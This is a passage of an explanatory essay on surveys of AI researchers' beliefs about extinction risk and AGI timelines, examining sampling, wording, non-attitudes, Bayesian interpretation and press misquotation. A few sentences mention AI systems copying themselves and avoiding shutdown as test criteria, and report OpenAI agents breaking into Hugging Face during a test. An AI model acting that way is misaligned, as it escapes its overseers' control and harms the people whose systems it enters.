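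Even a strong link would not show that reading about safety makes people worry, because people who worry are more likely to read about it. Field's survey included a small experiment on this question, in which each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. However, with only 87 people across four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and one short passage can teach people only a little about the arguments.

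One of Field's statements, which had little to do with either cluster, was that some AIs, now or in the future, "may be moral patients", beings whose welfare we should care about. Among respondents, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. The word "may" makes the statement easy to agree with, since even someone who thinks this very unlikely can accept that it is possible. The statement also mixes a factual question, whether an AI could feel anything, with a moral question about what we would owe it.

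*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and the public about AI systems with experiences of their own. The philosophers David Chalmers and Jeff Sebo helped design the survey, and the team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Researchers' technical knowledge may be less of an advantage in judging whether a system has experiences than on other questions, because a person can understand every calculation in a system and still not know whether it feels anything.

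### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers often have to guess what their colleagues believe, for example when choosing a topic that reviewers will take seriously. The NLP Community Metasurvey tested these guesses in May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT came out. After each group of statements, respondents estimated what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues then averaged the guesses, treating each as the midpoint of its band.

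| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
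| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The survey's design explains part of these gaps. Someone with no idea of the answer will probably choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. The average guess was close to 50% for both of the widest gaps, so respondents may have been unsure what their colleagues thought rather than confidently wrong.

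Ignorance can't explain everything in the table, though. Half of respondents criticised research on explainable models, but the average guess was 36%, further from the middle of the scale than the true figure. Respondents also got the order of some opinions wrong. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed in scaling and that under 40% thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, but the real figures were 17% and 50%. Random guessing would make the two opinions look equally popular rather than reverse their order.

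The guesses may also have been right about the field and the sample unrepresentative. Only about 5% of the target population took part, and the team recruited heavily on Twitter. If 47% of the whole field believed in scaling, non-believers would have had to reply about 4.3 times as often as believers to produce the survey's result, and there is no obvious reason why they would. On insights from related sciences, even among industry researchers, who were less keen, 68% agreed, compared with an average guess of 53%.

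Michael and colleagues think that prominent people and social media may give a misleading picture of the field. In 2022 researchers were reading a lot about the success of large models, and may have assumed that most of their colleagues were convinced. Respondents' guesses were no more accurate when they were confident. Those who were completely confident missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, while those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5.

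Such mistakes affect what people work on. A PhD student who wants to use ideas from linguistics may drop the project because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, although half the field thinks such ideas are necessary. Other researchers may spend pages defending a position that most readers already hold, or build on an assumption that most readers reject. The team took the idea for its survey from a similar survey of philosophers organised by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field reflects "what most people think most people think".

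It is less clear why the field doesn't already do more work of this kind when 82% want neighbouring sciences to have more priority. Researchers may have false beliefs about their colleagues' views. Michael et al. also suggest that few people know how to get useful results from such work. The statement also shares a weakness with ESPAI's question about safety research, since respondents could ask for more of one thing without saying what they would give up.

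NLP researchers were good at predicting their colleagues' views on AGI. In the 2022 survey, 58% said that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents expected the field to be split. One PhD student interviewed in 2025 said that academics who talk about AI improving itself risk looking like crackpots. If NLP researchers kept quiet about AGI in 2022, it was probably not because they thought hardly any of their colleagues took it seriously.

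## Can a survey inform even if its forecasts are wrong?

Researchers' guesses about one another's opinions would be worth knowing even if no researcher could predict the future of AI. Katja Grace makes a similar but broader case for ESPAI in AI Impacts' FAQ, where she calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

Her first reason is that people have often said or assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity, which could reassure the public if it were true. The survey answers show that this claim is false, even if the respondents are bad at forecasting, because the claim is about what researchers believe.

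Her second reason is that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government that speeds up a technology is guessing that the harms will be small, and one that regulates it strictly is guessing that they could be large. When there is no trustworthy model, Grace would rather hear from many fairly well-informed people than rely on the "unacknowledged guesses" of whoever makes the decision. She does not want anyone to act on the exact numbers, and thinks it is often better to study the problem urgently and in more depth.

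Surveys can be informative even when their forecasts are wrong, because people's beliefs affect what they do. Households are poor forecasters of inflation, but central banks regularly ask them how much they expect because people who expect prices to rise may demand higher wages. Researchers' expectations can similarly help explain which problems they work on, which open letters they sign and what regulation they would support.

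Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon. He said this when announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to work on safety. He had already spent years on the subject, so the new belief may explain his choice of job but not his interest in safety. A survey can show how many researchers share his view, which news stories like this cannot. But ESPAI does not follow respondents to see whether their beliefs change their work.

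Disagreement is also informative, because the wide spread of answers shows that researchers have no agreed method for estimating the risk. Someone who knew only that the median estimate was 5% might think they had calculated it, as engineers calculate the load on a bridge. The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The article compares a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, from nine forecasters, with a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century, from a larger group. Part of that gap exists because the two groups were forecasting different events, and one forecast covered an extra hundred years. Véliz is still right that opinions differ enormously, but she can know this only if the surveys recorded those opinions correctly.

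### Three inferences

Suppose a survey finds a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. A reader might conclude that the respondents think the risk is about 5%, that AI researchers in general think so, or that the risk really is about 5%. The first conclusion requires clear questions and respondents with reasonably stable opinions. The second also requires a representative sample of the field. Only the third, about the risk itself, requires researchers' opinions to be accurate.

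| Problem | Conclusion it directly weakens |
|---|---|
| Answers change with the wording | What respondents think |
| Respondents make up an answer on the spot | What respondents think |
| Sceptics decline to take part | What the field thinks |
| The list of invited people leaves out part of the field | What the field thinks |
| Earlier forecasts were wrong | What will happen |
| Researchers lack relevant knowledge | What will happen |
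| Researchers take their opinions from one another | What will happen |

A problem near the top of the table also undermines everything below it, but not the reverse. If respondents don't believe their own answers, those answers can't show what the field thinks or what will happen. By contrast, researchers in 2022 expected AI to take much longer to write good essays than it did, but that doesn't mean they secretly expected it sooner. We know how much ChatGPT surprised them only because the survey had recorded their expectations. However, forecasts that look almost random may be a sign that respondents had no real opinion.

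Émile Torres, of Case Western Reserve University, says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. The article supports this with the 2012 finding about experts' timelines that turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Torres's objection is to using the polls as forecasts, and it doesn't affect what they show about opinion.

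How much a survey has to get right depends on the claim it is used to support. To refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried, Grace needs only a reasonable number of sincere respondents, even if they aren't typical. To say that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, she needs a representative sample, and the claim could be false if worried researchers were modestly more likely to respond. To say that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, she would also need researchers to be good judges of the risk, and she does not claim that they are.

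### Answers from people without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of political surveys in which interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Between interviews, many people changed sides on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but they did not. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and that the rest were answering more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

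People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they questioned in the Cincinnati area took a position on the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had made up.

The extinction-or-disempowerment question seems likely to produce non-attitudes, since it asks busy people for a number that few of them have had to work out. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. AI Impacts cites this to show that activists did not produce the result, but it is less reassuring about non-attitudes, because these respondents had not had much chance to form an opinion.

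Finding the same 5% in several surveys doesn't show that it reflects settled opinions. If people without an opinion tend to choose a small round number, every large sample will contain about the same proportion of 5% answers, even if each person would give a different answer a month later.

A better reply is that the median was 9% among the people who had thought most about the subject, including those who said they had thought enough to have their own views. Leaving out the people most likely to be making up an answer therefore raises the estimate. This shows that the concern is not just a product of made-up answers, though it does not make 9% the better estimate.

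Converse's conclusion is also disputed. In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from people lacking opinions. AI surveys have vague questions too. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, while 3.9% said that it can never exist. Another 5.9% thought that even superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts in many fields, is already here. All these researchers can try the same publicly available systems, so they probably disagree largely about what the words mean.

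AI Impacts could find out how serious the problem is by asking a few hundred respondents the same questions a month later. If people who had thought a lot about AI gave similar answers both times and others did not, Converse's explanation would fit. If everyone's answers varied, the questions would be the more likely cause. ESPAI's usual design does not allow this comparison because it draws a new sample each time.

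Even a stable answer can be hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that, inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. One respondent may write 10% after weeks of thought, while another may write it because she has no idea but can't rule out a catastrophe. The second estimate might change completely after one good conversation. Survey designers could distinguish the two by also asking respondents what range of estimates they consider reasonable.

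Some people may not say what they believe. Véliz suspects that, for some, warnings about AI are partly a marketing strategy. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, makes the opposite accusation in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. Both are describing people who speak publicly under their own names. ESPAI does not publish names next to answers, so its respondents have less reason to exaggerate or hide their fears. ESPAI is therefore a better guide to what researchers believe than a collection of press quotations, though a respondent who wanted to influence the headlines could still exaggerate.

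### What do AI researchers know about extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody should base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They argued this in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reposted the essay in 2026 with a new introduction, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they considered the latest estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

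Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability can be based on past cases, theory or someone's judgment. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of earlier species that built machines more intelligent than themselves. For asteroids, scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

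Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months in 2022 trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants also explained their forecasts in writing, but Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

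This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement of the danger. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that such numbers mainly reflect how much each group of participants "fret about AI", and measuring that is a good use of a survey. They go too far in saying that policymakers should ignore surveys that only present researchers' combined estimates. A minister can use a survey to learn whether researchers would welcome more safety funding without believing any of its forecasts.

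The objection is also narrower than the titles may suggest. In the 2026 introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies to estimates of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. The objection therefore doesn't cover most of ESPAI's questions, including those about the 39 tasks.

The claim that AI researchers have "no special knowledge" is too sweeping, even about extinction. The risk depends on whether companies build extremely capable systems, whether engineers can control them, and whether an uncontrolled system could kill everyone. AI researchers should know more than most people about building and controlling AI, though nobody has experience with systems that capable. But they may know very little about viruses or missiles. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, Herbert Lin, a security researcher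 at Stanford, says that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says in the same report that a virus designed to kill everyone would probably not work, because so many steps of assembling it could go wrong.

A survey that asked about each part separately would make better use of what people know. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) offers a way to do this. It sorts the ways in which humanity might survive AI and uses them to make rough estimates of the chance that it does not. To take a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that humanity survives if progress stalls, if governments ban dangerous systems or if engineers learn to control them. Someone might give a 50% chance that progress does not stall, an 80% chance that governments then fail to impose a ban, and a 25% chance that engineers then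 fail too. The chance of disaster would be

0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 10%.

These numbers are still guesses, but a political scientist can dispute the 80% and an engineer the 25%, whereas a respondent who writes only "10%" gives them no separate estimates to dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is right about extinction, because exaggerating tiny risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that they never go below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

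The number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the set-up. By this article's calculation, about 80,000 would be enough if both people forecast the same events, and around a thousand if all the events had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle. But there aren't a thousand comparable catastrophes on which to test forecasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion still holds for extinction.

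But their own recommendations also involve guessing. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. This is close to Grace's point that policymakers have to bet on a view of the future.

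### Can anyone test these claims?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a related objection in the Scripps News report. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong, or they become like religious arguments. A prediction of extinction with no date or mechanism is hard to falsify, but anyone with enough money can test a claim about researchers' opinions by surveying the same population again.

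Nate Soares replies that the details of how AI would kill people don't matter, because a sufficiently advanced system would find methods that humans can't imagine. He could be right, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner is confident because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners, and no such record exists for superintelligent machines. Xing calls arguments like Soares's "handwaving" and says that legislation needs measurable evidence.

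Surveys can help by asking which nearer events would change people's minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with one group worried about AI and another sceptical. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their views. The worried group would become less worried if AI progressed for several more years without showing such abilities.

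These answers show what the two groups disagree about, which a median of 5% can't. The sceptics want to see dangerous behaviour before they worry, while the others think the theory is already reason enough. The answers don't make extinction itself testable, and people may not change their minds as they said they would.

### When is concern evidence of danger?

A survey can be informative even if its respondents know nothing about the risk. Whether their concern is also evidence of danger depends on how common that concern would be if there were no danger.

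Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how this works. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose you begin by giving a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. If it is, you think there is an 80% chance that a survey would find widespread concern among researchers. If it isn't, you think there is still a 40% chance, because researchers watch films, read alarming headlines and can be mistaken. The survey then finds widespread concern. Your new probability that AI is dangerous should be

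(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08 / 0.44 = 18%.

The result depends greatly on the 40%:

| Chance of widespread concern if AI is not dangerous | Your probability of danger if the survey finds concern | Your probability of danger if it finds little concern |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |

In the top row, researchers are just as likely to worry whether or not there is anything to worry about, so the survey should not change your estimate, even though it measures their opinions accurately. In the bottom row, researchers rarely worry without good reason, and the same survey result raises your estimate from 10% to almost 50%.

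Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think the truth is near the top row. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear that it will do great harm, even if it is harmless. But researchers also see how often their systems misbehave and how hard it is to fix them. If AI were easy to control, that experience would probably calm at least some of them.

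The last column of the table matters for Grace's first reason, which is that if nobody working in AI were worried, the public would have strong grounds for reassurance. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that widespread concern is some evidence of danger, because if one finding would lower your estimate of the danger, the opposite finding must raise it. Critics can consistently call the surveys worthless as evidence of danger only if they would also have ignored a survey in which every researcher was calm.

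Evidence about which row is right would have to come from outside the survey, for example from how often scientists in other fields have feared technologies that proved safe. In 1974, leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The disasters they feared have not happened, but either the experiments were always safe or the rules may have prevented an accident.

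### A thousand answers are not a thousand observations

The Bayesian example treated the whole survey as one piece of evidence. A thousand researchers' answers would count for much more than that only if the researchers had formed their opinions independently.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each researcher has a 60% chance of being concerned if AI is dangerous and a 50% chance if it isn't. One researcher's opinion is then very weak evidence. Each concerned answer multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and each unconcerned answer multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If 580 out of 1,000 researchers are concerned and all of them are independent, the odds are multiplied by

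1.2⁵⁸⁰ × 0.8⁴²⁰ ≈ 167,000.

A person who began with a 10% probability of danger would end up more than 99.99% sure, which is absurd.

The answers should not be treated as independent, because their correlation is surely above zero, though its actual size is unknown. The formula for correlated milestones, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), gives a rough correction. If researchers' opinions have a correlation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the actual danger, 1,000 answers are worth only about ten independent ones. With the same 58% concerned, the probability of danger then rises from 10% to just 11%. Asking a million researchers would hardly help, because at this correlation no number of answers can be worth more than ten independent ones.

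Researchers may make the same mistake without copying one another, either because similar people enter the field or because they have similar experiences. Lin says in the Scripps News report that there is something "very seductive" about making a computer come to life, and thinks this leads people to expect limitless progress. Published results can also influence later answers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters may use the medians from the 2022 tournament as a starting point. The same could happen with ESPAI, because its 2023 invitation linked to a page about the previous survey, and the extinction results appeared some way down that page.

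Direct persuasion may matter less than expected. Few people changed their minds in the tournament, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people mostly keep the views they held when they joined the field. If so, their survey answers are still correlated, because the field attracts people with similar views.

Shared influences can make researchers worry too little as well as too much. If Field and colleagues' interviewees are right, frontier companies encourage talk of AI improving itself and universities discourage it. Surveying more people from both places isn't enough to correct for these pressures.

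A survey can measure what the field thinks even if its forecasts are wrong. If every researcher had taken their view of the risk from AI from the same book, a survey with a fair sample would still report that view correctly. The shared source would matter only if someone treated the researchers' agreement as confirmation that the book was right.

Comparing groups with different influences would help, since agreement between people who have read different things and worked in different places is better evidence than agreement within one laboratory. ESPAI's respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines may add little to such a comparison. They have had little chance to absorb other people's arguments on the subject, which may make their views more independent but also leaves them with little to base an opinion on.

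## How are the results used in policy and public debate?

Most people know these surveys only from a number quoted in a news article or an argument. That audience can be large. AI Impacts notes that the paper on the first ESPAI was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Its page about the 2022 survey lists ten notable citations, five of them in the *New York Times*. Many of the numbers mean something different in the article than they did in the questionnaire.

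### A poll that didn't ask about danger

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He criticised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which cited the surveys Bostrom had run with Müller. Etzioni's evidence was a poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title the association gives for long and significant work in the field.

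According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows a single question on Oren Etzioni's behalf. They were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty replied.

| Answer | Share | People |
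|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts saw no threat, although none of these answers is about danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that most experts can expect a danger to be more than 25 years away and still think it serious, as with climate change. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as someone who wasn't worried.

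Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own figure. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of the hundred had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. An outcome that is bad "on balance" may also fall far short of a threat to humanity. Etzioni's poll had more respondents and a higher response rate, but its question didn't test the claim in his headline.

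Etzioni replied that November, apologising for having quoted an insult to Bostrom and agreeing that claims about AI risk should be based on data. He did not explain how answers about dates could show what people thought about danger.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked *New York Times* readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They then described ESPAI 2022. This is how their description compares with the survey:

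| Essay | Survey |
|---|---|
| "Over 700" people answered | 738 people answered at least part of the survey, but only 162 answered this question |
| They were researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" | They had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, whoever their employer was |
| Half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Correct for this version of the question |
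| The cause would be "future A.I. systems" | The cause would be "human inability to control" such systems |

The small number of answers matters less than it may seem, because the software assigned the question at random. If half of 162 people give a particular answer, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, compared with just under four for 738 people.

The last row is more serious, because the essay described the general question but gave the result for the loss-of-control version. The general version had a median of 5%, so at least half of the 149 people who answered it gave 5% or less. When Grace first published the results, she pointed out that the loss-of-control figure was "weirdly more" than the general one.

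Harari and his co-authors could have made nearly the same point with better evidence. On the question about long-run outcomes, 48% of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. To its credit, the essay also mentioned disempowerment, which many later reports left out.

The comparison with an aeroplane is more misleading than the statistics. Engineers can inspect a plane and study the records of thousands of earlier flights, and their 10% would apply to one journey. The researchers were considering systems that nobody had built, and their question had no time limit. AI Impacts had told them that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses". An engineer who could only guess whether a plane would crash would not let anyone board it, but that argument rests on ignorance and does not depend on the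 10% figure.

People can also make a survey's results sound less worrying than they are. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, published the same month, AI Impacts warned readers that "median 5%" meant at least half of the researchers had given an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, not that about 5% of them expected one.

### Five percent in the headlines

When AI Impacts published the 2023 results in January 2024, Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, left out disempowerment and presented the median answer as the view of researchers in general. The article's first sentence added that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the survey asked about losing control of AI in a separate question, where the median was 10%. The body of the article did quote the team's warning that experts' predictions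 are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority put the chance at 5%, but they had put it at 5% or more. It also reported that nearly 58% agreed that AI could have catastrophic consequences. That was the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who considered such an outcome possible was higher, because it also included people who gave lower chances, such as 2%.

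Critics soon objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to these questions could support alarming conclusions.

The question on long-run outcomes asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. A respondent who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly if it does, sees only a 2.5% chance that both will happen. An article that reports this answer as 5% without the condition doubles the respondent's estimate. But the three versions of the question about human extinction or disempowerment do not ask respondents to assume HLMI, and their medians were still 5% or 10%.

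Tim van Erven objected that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. This criticism fits the coverage better than the survey, in which far more respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about most other scenarios. Gizmodo mentioned those results well below the headline. A newspaper could have used the same survey for an article about deepfakes, or about the 68% of researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

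Scientific American ran the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". To support that claim, the magazine needed a better estimate of the risk, or evidence that researchers were less worried than their answers suggested. The critics it quoted offered neither, and in the line under the headline the magazine claimed only that the survey "may have been biased".

### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the AAAI published a report by its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. It included a survey of 475 people, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. People who doubt that AGI will arrive soon have often cited this figure.

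The question was about a method, though, and did not ask for a date. Suppose that a respondent gives scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2030, and gives some new idea a separate 40% chance of doing so. She belongs to the 76%, but her total chance of AGI by 2030 is

1 − (0.90 × 0.60) = 46%.

Respondents also had to decide what "current AI approaches" included. They might have disagreed, for example, about whether reasoning models, then fairly new, were a new method or more scaling.

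The figure is still some evidence against very early dates. If the methods that companies are spending most of their money on won't work, AGI will require a new idea, and nobody can predict when someone will have it. But the figure is weak evidence for any particular date, and ESPAI asks about dates directly.

Some people use the 76% to argue that nobody needs to worry about AGI yet. That doesn't fit very well with another result from the same survey, in which 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The survey doesn't fit the case for a halt either, since 70% opposed the idea that AGI research should stop until people can fully control the resulting systems.

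### What the numbers do in documents for governments

A month after Etzioni's article, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report cited the finding from Müller and Bostrom's survey that half of respondents gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and used the survey as an example of how a government could monitor progress. It suggested that such surveys were most useful if repeated often enough to show changes in expert opinion. The committee behind the report concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

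Ten years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* used ESPAI to suggest more urgency. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published it mainly for the US government. Language models wrote most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The summary begins by observing that forecasts of AGI have moved much closer, citing among its examples ESPAI's date for HLMI, which moved thirteen years earlier.

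The report finds the same movement in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and argues that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But surveys and markets are not very independent, since researchers and traders read the same news and try the same chatbots. Models based on computing power are a better check, though ChatGPT may have influenced the people who build them too.

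RAND's report advises planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios, as they already do for a conflict over Taiwan. They prepare for such a conflict because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on its probability. RAND's advice would be much the same if ESPAI's date for HLMI were ten years earlier or later.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by dozens of countries, also cites estimates from experts and superforecasters. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may have to act before they have good evidence of a danger or wait until it is too late. Widely different estimates illustrate that dilemma but don't show how a government should respond to it.

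A government needs stronger evidence to restrict people than to make plans. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, because a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A median from ESPAI can't meet that standard alone, since AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents to justify their percentages. But the median can help justify spending on research or contingency plans, where a mistake would mostly cost money.

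RAND's researchers also point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a proposed law would make it less likely. They therefore recommend asking how forecasts would change under different policies.

The missing condition also makes low estimates hard to use as an argument against regulation. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimists may be optimistic because they expect governments to restrict AI. Suppose that a researcher gives a 1% chance of catastrophe if governments regulate AI strictly and 10% if they don't, and is 90% sure that they will. Her overall estimate is

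0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%.

A politician who quotes the 1.9% as a reason not to regulate would be removing the main reason why it is so low.

### The autumn of 2026

According to NDTV, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. Journalists were looking for figures on how worried people should be.

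The Irish Times reported that a whistleblower at Anthropic had put the chance that all humans would be killed before the next World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10%. This claim combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance for the decade would mean about a 4% chance by the 2030 World Cup.

NDTV quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that a 10% chance did not seem unreasonable. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) includes the rest of his answer, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Even professional forecasters can be careless with such quotations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes a 25% estimate of human extinction to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Amodei told Axios in 2025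 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters much milder than extinction.

A survey avoids some of these problems, because everyone answers a fixed question. But readers still need to know what the question was. Bloomberg asked in September whether AI would kill us all, and used results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Insider.gr gives the figures in its Greek account of the article:

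| Median chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These are estimates of the chance of a terrible disaster that most people would survive, so they don't directly answer Bloomberg's question. They should be at least as high as the same people's estimates for extinction. The experts' 5% by 2100 happens to match ESPAI's 2023 median for extinction or disempowerment, but LEAP's question also covers disasters that humanity would recover from.

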